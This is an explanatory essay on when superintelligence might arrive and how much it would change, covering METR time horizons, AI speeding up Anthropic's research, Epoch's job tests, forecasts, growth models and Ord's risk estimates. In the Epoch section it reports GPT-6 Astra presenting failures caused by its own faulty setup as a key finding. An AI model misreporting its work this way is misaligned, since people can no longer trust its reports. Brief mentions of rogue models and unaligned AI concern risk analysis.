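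The inventor Ray Kurzweil argues that technology as a whole improves exponentially, although each individual technology follows an S-curve, with a slow start, a period of rapid growth and then a plateau. In his account, a new technology takes over when the old one plateaus, as transistors did from vacuum tubes, and each S-curve is steeper than the last. He extends the exponential trend to forecast a merger of human and machine intelligence in the mid-2040s.

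Whether a cascade of technologies produces exponential growth depends on when each one arrives. If each raises capability tenfold and takes ten years to arrive, capability rises ten-million-fold in 70 years. If the first takes ten years, the second 20 and the third 40, capability rises only a thousandfold over the same period. If the intervals keep doubling, capability grows roughly as time to the power 3.3, which any exponential eventually overtakes. Kurzweil's law therefore assumes that new technologies will keep arriving on schedule.

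Theodore Modis, who supplied much of the data in Kurzweil's 2005 book, thinks the whole cascade is itself the middle of an S-curve, because anything that grows under competition meets limits. Kurzweil replies that they disagree only about how long the levelling off will take. But Modis's method can fail too. In the early 2000s he fitted an S-curve to the spread of the internet and expected use to settle at around 72%. In the United States it is now about 92% and still rising. Modis had called the forecast notional, but this should have been an easy case, since the share of people using the internet can't exceed 100%.

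The two are hard to tell apart from early data. On the standard S-curve, called a logistic curve, a quantity *x* with a ceiling *K* grows at the rate

*a*(1 − *x*/*K*)

as a proportion of its size, where *a* is the starting rate. At a tenth of the ceiling, growth is only 10% slower than at the start. Something that used to double every four months would double about every 4.4 months, and noisy measurements could easily hide the difference.

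In *Making AI Inevitable*, Mark Fisher and John Severini of Georgetown University conclude that the two camps in this dispute disagree more about how history works than about technology. They call those who expect AI to transform society "transformationalists". Strong transformationalists think the change is inevitable, and weak ones only likely. Weak sceptics project a different trend from the same history, while strong sceptics doubt that anyone can usefully predict technology decades ahead. The economist Daron Acemoglu, for example, refused to estimate AI's effects more than ten years out.

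This is a fair account of arguments about 2045, which no experiment can settle now. It fits short-range forecasts less well, because anyone can check them within a year or two. Fisher and Severini wrote in January 2025, and new evidence since then bears on several of the doubts they report.

### What METR's time horizon measures

The trend that people most often extrapolate is now METR's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled people to attempt more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long the successful attempts take. An AI agent then tries each task six times. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which has the form

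chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the time horizon, at which the agent succeeds half the time, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, the agent succeeds on two-thirds of tasks half as long as *h*, and on four-fifths of tasks a quarter as long.

The horizon measures difficulty, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent works for two hours. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that an agent can do everything an employee does in two hours, because the tasks have clear goals that a computer can check, and the people METR times are like new contractors who don't know the project.

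When METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and the horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November 2026 models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase per year.

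A working year is about 50 working weeks, so going from a one-week horizon to a one-year horizon takes about 5.6 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, models would get there in the summer of 2028, or in early 2030 at the older rate of seven months.

No time horizon, however long, corresponds to superintelligence, because METR measures tasks by how long they take people, and a task that no person could complete has no such time. The measure can show AI catching up with skilled workers on certain tasks and completing longer ones, but it can't show how far AI has surpassed those workers.

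The measurements are becoming less reliable as models improve. The newsletter Understanding AI noted that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved some of METR's hardest problems, so nobody could tell whether its apparent leap was real or a statistical artefact. METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, but had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest. In May it warned that any horizon above 16 hours was unreliable. In June, METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 its 38 hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit to the model's ability. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the model chose poor measures of success in an open-ended task.

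*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, added much longer and more open-ended tasks. The models did well on tasks whose answers a computer could check, but worse on tasks that needed judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff asked models to design new tests of AI and found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

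The gap may be far wider in ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons inferred from benchmark scores with data on how OpenAI's and Google's own staff use AI. At 80% success, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for the same models and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon was about 12 minutes, according to Naam.

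Some of this gap could come from requests that nobody could fulfil. If 15% of requests were impossible, a model would have to succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall, so its horizon would look very short. But under METR's formula, a constant share of impossible requests shortens every horizon by the same factor, so it can't explain Naam's other finding, that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. People may have given the newer models harder work, but until someone shows that, Naam's data are a good reason not to treat METR's trend as a forecast of when AI will be able to do whole jobs.

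### Is AI speeding up its own development?

AI capabilities would improve faster if AI helped build its successors, the first step in Good's intelligence explosion. METR looked for this at Anthropic between August and October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks there, held about fifteen interviews, and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing.

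Their main evidence is Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025 it has risen 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the causes add up, then without AI's help Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before.

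Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the change, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is the best evidence so far that the process Good described has begun. But outsiders can't check much of it, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). METR also found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold in July (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

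The assessment measures speed on well-specified tasks. A single doubling of that speed would bring superintelligence closer by an unknown number of years, but one year of data can't show an intelligence explosion.

### How models do at a research organisation's work

The research group Epoch AI tested whether AI can do its employees' jobs. Its staff gave models tasks from their own work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and graded the results by hand against the standard they expect of one another. In October, the best two models met 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

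Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of those pieces of work if a person had submitted it, and the models may have met the easier requirements first, so the 65% figure does not mean AI is 65% of the way to doing the job. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set too low a text limit for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models.

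Epoch repeated the tests in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task, although Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, though the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempts.

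These averages also understate progress, because Epoch drops a task once AI can do it. For example, it removed a basic chart-making task before the October tests because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. But even a score of 100% would mean only that a model could replace a competent employee of a small research group, which is closer to human-level AI than to superintelligence.

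Even human-level AI may have no clear arrival date. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, defines AGI as AI that is as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks people do on a computer, and calls Fable 5.2 "almost" there. The model is far ahead of people at some tasks and well behind at others. Someone who requires an AI to match people at the tasks people do best will give a later date than someone who averages over all tasks, even if they agree about what the AI can do.

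### What surveys and forecasters say about dates

In January 2024, the research group AI Impacts released the best-known survey of AI researchers, which covered 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Respondents estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, assuming that science continued without major disruption. Their combined forecast was a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. A year earlier, the 50% date had been 2060.

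AI Impacts asked other respondents when machines would be able to take over every occupation, and the 50% date was 2116. A machine that does every task better and more cheaply than people could also do every job, so this date should be close to the 2047 date for such machines, but it is 69 years later. The researchers evidently had no firm estimate that held across both questions, so neither date deserves much weight on its own.

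More recent forecasts mostly predict earlier dates, though they don't all predict the same thing. At the end of 2024, the median forecast on Metaculus for a "general AI" was 2031, whereas in 2020 the median was about 50 years away. To count, a system has to pass a long Turing test, assemble a model car from instructions, and do well in tests of knowledge and programming.

The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel, which began in 2025, includes more than 300 experts, as well as superforecasters and members of the public. Panelists divided their probability among three scenarios for 2030. In the fastest, AI outperforms any human software engineer, shortens years of research to days or weeks, and develops new cures for cancer on its own. The average expert gave this scenario about 23% and the slowest, in which AI is little more than a useful assistant, about 28%. The fastest scenario is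 close to superintelligence in science and engineering, so the panel is more relevant here than surveys about human-level AI.

The earliest dates come from people who follow the measured trends closely. In early 2026, *METR time horizons now 10x year* estimated a median of about three years to AGI, based on the rate of progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, depicted AI going from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they raised to about 75% in July. At 65%, the same jump would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. They expect it to take longer, before counting any help from AI, because computing power and the number of researchers will grow more slowly.

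### Who underestimated progress, and by how much

Nobody can check forecasts of superintelligence yet, but the target dates of many shorter-range predictions have passed. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened.

| What people forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI solves a major unsolved problem in mathematics | about 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |
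| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | reached in April 2026 |
| Yearly rate of revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic combined | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

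Todd's forecasts for the two tests were higher than most, so the typical forecaster missed by even more. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months. People who work on measuring AI also underestimated progress. Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), written by someone who works at METR, reports that the year's predictions about software, made on 14 January, looked much too conservative within weeks.

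One cause was that Todd had mistakenly treated a rise from 2% to 4% on a test as tiny, when it is a doubling, like a rise from 10% to 20%. Another was that Todd was unsure whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and so made a forecast between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued.

These results are strong evidence against the idea that AI forecasts are mostly hype. They also weaken the case for relying on superforecasters for AI, since they did worst despite having the best record on geopolitics. But nearly all the large misses are in mathematics and programming, where a computer or an expert can check the answer. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected little effect on GDP or employment by now. Moving every date for superintelligence forward by the same proportion would assume that AI's judgement will improve as fast as its mathematics, and METR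 and Epoch have found that its judgement lags behind.

### The technical case for doubt

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, has long argued that language models will not lead to human-level AI. A language model writes one token, or fragment of a word, at a time. If each token has a chance *e* of making the answer wrong and the model never recovers, an answer of *n* tokens stays correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. At *e* = 0.1%, that probability is 37% for a thousand tokens and about 1 in 22,000 for ten thousand.

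The formula is right, but it assumes that a single error ruins the whole output, which is no longer how the models work. An agent that completes a week's worth of programming writes far more than ten thousand tokens, and it succeeds because it runs its code, sees what fails and corrects it.

LeCun's other argument has held up better. He thinks models learn too little about the world from text. He estimates that a four-year-old has taken in about as much data through the eyes as the largest language models get from nearly all public text, and understands physical objects much better. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to build systems that learn to predict what happens in the world. METR and Epoch ran their tests on computers, so the results can't refute his claim about the physical world. The failures of judgement they found fit his view that something is missing, but don't show that language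 models can never acquire it. If he is right, his own method might supply it, so his argument applies to only one route to superintelligence.

**Data.** In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that developers would use up the stock of public human writing between 2026 and 2032. *Making AI Inevitable* reports a deeper objection from Acemoglu, that models that learn from what people do will at best match people, and risk "model collapse", in which they deteriorate by training on their own output. This objection has already failed in mathematics, where reinforcement learning lets a model try many solutions and learn from the ones that pass a check. The model needs no human example to copy, and the check filters out bad output. The objection remains plausible where nobody can check the answer quickly, as with the choice of a research direction.

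**Energy and chips.** Epoch AI also estimated in 2024 that by 2030 there would be enough electricity and chips for a training run about 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's. After that, growth at the recent pace would be much harder to sustain. *METR time horizons now 10x year* argues that progress may slow sooner, in 2026 or 2027, because scaling up reinforcement learning will require much more computation. When reinforcement learning took up 1% of a company's training computation, increasing it tenfold would raise the total by only 9%. Once it takes up half, the same increase multiplies the total by 5.5. The reasoning is sound, but the slowdown had not appeared by November 2026, when the horizon was still growing about tenfold per year. A shortage of chips would delay superintelligence rather than rule it out, unless superintelligence needs more computation than people could ever supply.

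**Exaggeration.** In *「超知能」近づく？*, an essay in the Japanese edition of MIT Technology Review, Gebru and Bender (2026) argue that the summer's hacking incidents mainly exposed poor security and that the mathematical results were less new than they looked. They also object that talk of "rogue models" shifts blame from companies to their products. Their point about responsibility is fair, and poor security may well have made the hacking easier. But their argument about mathematics is out of date, since Todd notes that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October.

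Of these doubts, the one about judgement has the most evidence behind it. It can also be tested. If the sceptics are right, models will keep improving at tasks with checkable answers while their scores on work like Epoch's level off below the standard of a good employee. The rise in the top score from 65% to 82% within a month counts against that prediction, though it is only one increase.

### Harris on distant dates

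In his talk, Harris uses an analogy from Stuart Russell to argue that a distant date for superintelligence should not reassure us. If an alien civilisation told us that it would arrive in 50 years and that we should get ready, nobody would wait 40 years before thinking about it.

A late median forecast does not by itself justify doing nothing, because the same forecast can include a real chance of a much earlier date. In the AI Impacts survey from late 2023, respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but also a 10% chance that this would happen by 2027. If the safety work takes ten years, starting it in 2037 would mean accepting at least a 10% chance of finishing a decade or more too late.

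The aliens in this comparison are certain to come and have announced when, but sceptics dispute that either is true of superintelligence. The comparison also doesn't show how much to spend now. Suppose one person thinks there is a 50% chance of superintelligence within five years, another thinks it will take 50 years to reach the same chance, and both think the yearly chance is constant. The first then puts the chance in the next decade at 75% and the second at 13%. Both have reason to support safety research. But the first would want emergency powers over data centres and a treaty with China within a few years, while the second could reasonably spend more of this decade's money on preventing pandemics and nuclear war, and train researchers who will be useful later.

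Timing also affects which research is worth doing. Researchers who expect superintelligence by 2030 should study language models, because there is little time for anything to replace them. Those who expect it in 2070 have less reason to, since LeCun or someone else may have found a different method by then. Nobody could have tested safety methods on a large language model in 2016, when Harris gave his talk, because none existed.

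## Economic models and data on how much superintelligence would change

How much superintelligence would change is a separate question from when it will arrive. Economists and AI researchers have used three tests that are more precise than "civilisation-changing", which is too vague to check.

One possible change is economic growth far above the historical range. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) defines explosive growth as growth of more than 30% per year in gross world product, the combined output of all countries. World output now grows by about 3% per year, a rate that doubles it in about 23 years. At 30%, it would double in under three years and be almost 14 times as large after a decade.

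Another test compares AI with earlier revolutions. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy defined "transformative AI" as AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) ask whether AI could make growth about ten times faster, which they compare with the effect of the Industrial Revolution. A tenfold increase from 3% would give about the same 30% as Davidson's figure.

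The last test is whether machines can do most research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, set the threshold at AI that can by itself make technological improvements at least as good as those of human researchers, at the same cost. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) calculates that if total research effort grew fivefold per year once AI matched human researchers, a decade could bring more than 300 years' worth of technological progress.

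A society could pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, machines might do most mathematics research for years before the economy grew any faster.

### How machine researchers could make growth explode

Growth in world output sped up greatly over the last 10,000 years, but income per person in the leading economies has grown at a steady rate for the last 150. Davidson explains both facts with a feedback loop that stopped. More output once supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. Then people in rich countries began to have fewer children, so extra output no longer led to more people. If machines can do research, extra output can again pay for more researchers, in the form of machines.

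*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses a standard equation for the production of ideas:

growth rate of technology = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

Here *A* is the level of technology, *S* is the number of researchers and α is a constant. If λ is below 1, researchers partly duplicate one another's work, so doubling their number less than doubles their output. A larger β means that ideas get harder to find more quickly as technology advances.

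If the number of researchers grows at a steady rate *n*, technology eventually grows at λ*n*/β, the rate at which the extra researchers exactly offset the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses λ = 1 and β = 3. Research effort grew by about 4% per year between 1930 and 2015, so these values imply technological growth of about 1.3% per year. Steady progress has therefore required more and more researchers, and their number cannot keep growing forever if all of them are human.

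Now suppose that AI does all the research using a fixed stock of chips, and that doubling the level of technology doubles the research each chip can do. *S* then rises in proportion to *A*, and the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ − β). Growth accelerates if the ratio λ/β is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. This ratio is the same kind of return to research that Tadepalli estimated for AI. For the economy as a whole, Jones and Tonetti's values give a ratio of one-third, so growth would slow down. For AI software, Cunningham and colleagues put the ratio at about 1, because the efficiency of AI algorithms and the effort put into improving them have both roughly tripled each year.

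A second loop works even when returns to research are low. If machines can also do all the work of making more machines, their number *K* can grow without more people. Output is then *A* × *K*, where *A* is the level of technology. If people reinvest a share *s* of output, the stock of machines grows at a rate of *s* × *A* per year, ignoring wear. Doubling *A* doubles the growth rate, so growth keeps accelerating as long as technology keeps improving. This doesn't happen today because each extra machine adds less output than the last when there are no extra workers to run it.

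Erdil and Besiroglu consider the argument from standard models of research-driven growth relatively strong, because these models robustly predict explosive growth once AI can replace human labour. They also examine nine objections, including regulation and physical bottlenecks, and conclude that explosive growth is plausible but that high confidence in it is unwarranted. Trammell and Korinek also find that fully automating production would by itself dramatically raise growth, while automating research alone might not.

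*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines the two loops. In one simulation, AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, and the economy reaches a singularity within six years. Ord showed that a literal singularity is impossible if each round of improvement takes some minimum time, but output could still become enormous. Whether AI is close to fully automating software research is the more important question.

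Cunningham and colleagues try to measure how close it is. In their model, AI progress keeps accelerating without more chips or people if

return to research × gain in research effort per unit of AI capability × gain in capability from better algorithms > 1.

They measure capability with Epoch AI's index, and put the first factor at 1 and the third at 6.5. The second factor must therefore exceed about 15% per point on the index, where one point is the gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI had made them about four times as productive, after capability had risen 16 points since early 2025. That works out to about 9% per point (ln 4 ÷ 16).

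This is below the threshold, and the true figure is probably even lower, because the engineers likely overestimated their gains. But the result is uncertain. If the return to research were 1.8 instead of 1, 9% would be enough, and 1.8 is well within Tadepalli's range for research on efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues also think the gain per point is increasing. Their paper came out in September 2026, two months before METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

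Even a self-sustaining acceleration in AI progress could be narrow. AI might get rapidly better at optimising algorithms, where a computer can check the results, but not at running a hospital. It would then do more and more AI research without making the economy grow much faster.

### Why automating half the work might only double output

Economists who doubt that growth will explode soon usually point to bottlenecks. Suppose an economy has two equally important kinds of task, and its output is their harmonic mean:

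output = 2 ÷ (1/*a* + 1/*b*)

Both *a* and *b* start at 1, so output is 1. If AI makes the first kind of task ten times as productive, output rises to about 1.8. If AI makes it infinitely productive, 1/*a* falls to zero and output reaches 2, the limit unless *b* also rises. If workers then move to the second kind of task and double *b*, the limit rises to 4. But if AI can do both kinds of task, *a* and *b* can rise together and output has no limit.

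Jones and Tonetti call tasks that hold back the rest of the economy "weak links", and they give a more general formula. If AI makes tasks that account for a share *s* of the economy infinitely productive, and nothing else changes, output is multiplied by

(1 ÷ (1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one kind of task can make up for less of another. The harmonic mean has σ = 0.5, and the ceiling disappears as σ approaches 1.

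| Tasks that AI makes infinitely productive | Output multiplied by, if σ = 0.3 | if σ = 0.5 | if σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of the economy) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| All cognitive work (a third) | 1.2 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 95% of the economy | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

Jones and Tonetti use σ = 0.3, so even free and unlimited cognitive work would raise output by less than a fifth. But in the last row, output would rise twentyfold even with bottlenecks, about as much as American income per person has grown since the early nineteenth century.

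The speed of the change depends on how quickly AI removes the remaining weak links. Jones and Tonetti simulate two possibilities. In the first, machines keep improving as they have across American business since 1950. Growth rises from 2% per year to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than on the old trend. In the second, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. If such tasks remain, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at them, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% per year.

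Both simulations depend on estimates of past automation that Jones and Tonetti got by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over in each period. They call this a "heroic measurement". If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improved than workers drops from 3.6 percentage points per year to 0.1. Even the faster simulation may be too slow for AI, because its machines improve by only about 10% per year, while AI algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year. But many of the tasks not yet automated are physical, such as rewiring an old building or looking after a patient with dementia, and robots may improve more slowly than software.

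Charles Jones accepts that full automation could make growth explode, but he expects the last weak links to delay it. He thinks AI will probably be the most transformative technology of the modern era, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement between the two groups to how seriously each takes bottlenecks.

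Daron Acemoglu's well-known 2024 estimate covers ten years and the kinds of task that AI could do at the time, and leaves out full automation. He estimated that companies could profitably use AI for about 4.6% of tasks and would save about 14% of the cost of those tasks. Multiplying the two gives a productivity gain of about 0.66% over the decade, or less than 0.1% per year. Wells (2026), in *Will AI Investments Pay Off?*, quotes his conclusion that "it is difficult to arrive at very large macroeconomic gains".

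Jones and Tonetti note that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's inputs and got 0.7 percentage points of extra productivity growth per year, about ten times his estimate. Acemoglu's method is sensible for a known set of tasks, but his figure of 4.6% of tasks affected looks too low now that AI agents can finish a week's worth of programming. The method also can't predict the effect of a machine that does nearly everything.

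Bottlenecks that slow the benefits of AI need not slow its dangers. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) points out that someone could use an AI that is superhuman only at software engineering to hack the financial system or a virology lab. Slow economic growth would therefore be poor evidence that AI is safe.

### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect slow change, mainly because people and organisations take time to adapt. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They reject the idea that AI is like a separate species that could escape human control through intelligence alone.

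In slides for a talk on the essay, Narayanan treats inventing a method (such as language models), building products with it, and adopting those products as separate stages. Each can take years. A model can do well in tests without being reliable enough for a useful product, and organisations often have to change how they work before a product helps them much. For example, factory owners gained little at first from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came decades later, after they rearranged their factories around many small motors.

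Narayanan and Kapoor also think intelligence alone has limits. Developers of self-driving cars had to learn from years of driving on real roads, and more thinking could not have replaced all of that driving. Chance also limits what anyone can predict, so Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI to do little better than trained people at forecasting elections.

*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts that the effects may be gradual at first but says it doesn't follow that AI is like earlier technologies. This is right, because in the harmonic-mean economy, automating the first kind of task brings only a modest gain, and the ceiling disappears only when AI can also do the second kind. Someone who had seen only the first stage would underestimate the effect of the second stage. But the reply doesn't show that AI will reach the second stage, so it does little to undermine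 Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast for the next few decades.

Slow adoption by hospitals and law firms would also do little to slow AI research, because AI companies adopt their own tools quickly. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's July 2026 report that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. If there is an intelligence explosion, it could start inside a few companies while most other organisations are still working out how to use the previous generation of models. The resulting AI might then do much of the work of adapting those organisations.

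Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that regulators, customers and voters would still decide what the AI may do. These groups can also slow AI companies. Local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Greater intelligence might help a company design a better data centre, but the company would still need permission to build it.

A reviewer in Jotwell, a journal of legal reviews, warns that people will misread the label "normal", and adds that the essay's argument doesn't apply to laws against harms AI already causes, such as deepfakes. The warning is fair, since someone can expect AI to spread slowly and still want strict laws now.

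### What GDP and productivity data show so far

AI has so far affected the American economy mainly through spending on data centres. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, puts spending on these buildings and their equipment at about $840 billion per year, or 2.5% of GDP, a larger share than the telecoms boom of the late 1990s reached. But using the Federal Reserve's main economic model, he estimates that this spending has raised GDP by only about 0.3%. Spending has risen above its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP, but he assumes that three-quarters of the increase pays for imports, which don't add to American GDP. The effect rises to about 0.6% when he includes the rise in share prices, which makes people richer and more willing to spend.

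These estimates leave out any gains from using AI. Furman thinks such gains have begun but calls the signs "debatable and not large". If the gains stay small, companies will eventually have to slow their spending. If data-centre spending doubled every year, it would exceed American GDP within six years. Much of AI's recent progress has relied on a rapidly growing supply of chips, so AI may have to make the economy grow faster for that progress to continue.

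American productivity has risen, but economists disagree about how much of the rise is due to AI. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* reports that output per hour grew by about 2.5% in the year to early 2026. Total factor productivity, which also accounts for the amount of equipment, grew by only 0.07% after an adjustment for how hard people and machines were working.

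Researchers in two Federal Reserve studies also doubt that AI explains much of the rise. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, think most of it comes from changes that began before generative AI spread. Cakir Melek and Miller (2026), in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, find that productivity has grown faster in industries that use more AI, but that a few industries account for most of the overall gain and AI adoption explains little of it.

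Others see a larger effect. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson thinks the AI take-off is now visible (Fortune, 2026). Official revisions cut 2025 job gains from 584,000 to 181,000, which suggests that each worker produced more than earlier figures implied. Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, also changed his view in March 2026, after new data showed a large upward revision.

Furman's view falls in between. He told the Chinese news outlet Yicai in July that AI might have added about half a percentage point to productivity in total since 2019 (冯, 2026, *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*). He expects productivity to grow by about 2.5% per year, well below the 10% that some in Silicon Valley hope for.

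Surveys of companies help explain why the overall effect is small. For *AI, Productivity, and Work*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed American executives and found that AI use was "widespread but shallow". The executives also perceived larger gains than the measurements showed. Furman guesses that only about a tenth of companies have worked out how to use AI well, while some are less productive for now because they have hired people to experiment with it. Economists call a dip in productivity before a rise a J-curve. Syverson (2026) notes that earlier general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and the computer, eventually sped up productivity growth.

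AI's effect on research is much easier to see. Carollo and colleagues mention the apparent resolution in 2026 of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven million-dollar Millennium Prize problems, which asks whether the equations for flowing liquids and gases always have smooth solutions. Anthropic has also compared its models' decisions about AI research with those of human researchers. Cunningham and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. These results suggest that AI may pass the research test before the growth test. Even an important mathematical proof adds almost nothing to GDP, because nobody sells it.

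The data show that today's AI, as people use it, has not come close to producing explosive growth. They also give a reason to doubt Jones and Tonetti's faster simulation, which has growth above 4% from the start. But they can't show what would happen if a machine removed the remaining weak links. In the slower simulation, growth follows almost the same path for the next 75 years whether machines eventually do everything or people always have to do 3% of tasks. After that, growth explodes in the first case and falls towards 0.5% in the second.

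Researchers could get an earlier answer from other measurements. The Federal Reserve (2026) recommends watching whether AI's effects spread from investment to employment and productivity. Cunningham and colleagues want AI companies to publish how much they spend on human researchers and on computing power for research, and how much each new AI model contributes. If a one-point improvement in AI reliably raised research output by more than 15%, their economic model would predict a self-sustaining acceleration, perhaps years before it appeared in GDP.

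## Asteroids and supervolcanoes as yardsticks for AI risk

AI could be dangerous even if it changes the economy slowly. People on both sides of the debate compare it with asteroids and supervolcanoes to judge how dangerous it is. Those who fear superintelligence argue that it is a much larger risk than natural disasters that governments already study. Sceptics argue that AI forecasters, unlike astronomers, have no evidence for their estimates.

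### Ord's table of risks

The best-known comparison is in the philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice*. He estimated the chance that each danger would cause an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years.

| Danger | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| Exploding star | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| Asteroid or comet | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
| All natural dangers together | about 1 in 10,000 |
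| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Engineered pandemic | 1 in 30 |
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| All dangers together | 1 in 6 |

Unaligned AI is, roughly, AI that pursues goals people don't share. On these figures it is 1,000 times as dangerous as supervolcanoes and 100,000 times as dangerous as asteroids and comets.

Ord discussed the table in episode *#72* of the 80,000 Hours podcast (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020). He said the table contains his own judgements, while the scientific numbers, such as the chance of a 10 km asteroid hitting Earth, are in the main text. He published his judgements because readers told only that a risk is "serious" can't tell whether he means one in ten or one in a million.

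Even the figures for natural disasters are partly guesses. If super-eruptions happen every 17,000 years, as Rougier's team estimates, the chance of one is about 1 in 170 per century. Ord's 1 in 10,000 therefore implies that about one super-eruption in 60 would permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Nobody has measured that fraction, although volcanologists have evidence for how often super-eruptions happen.

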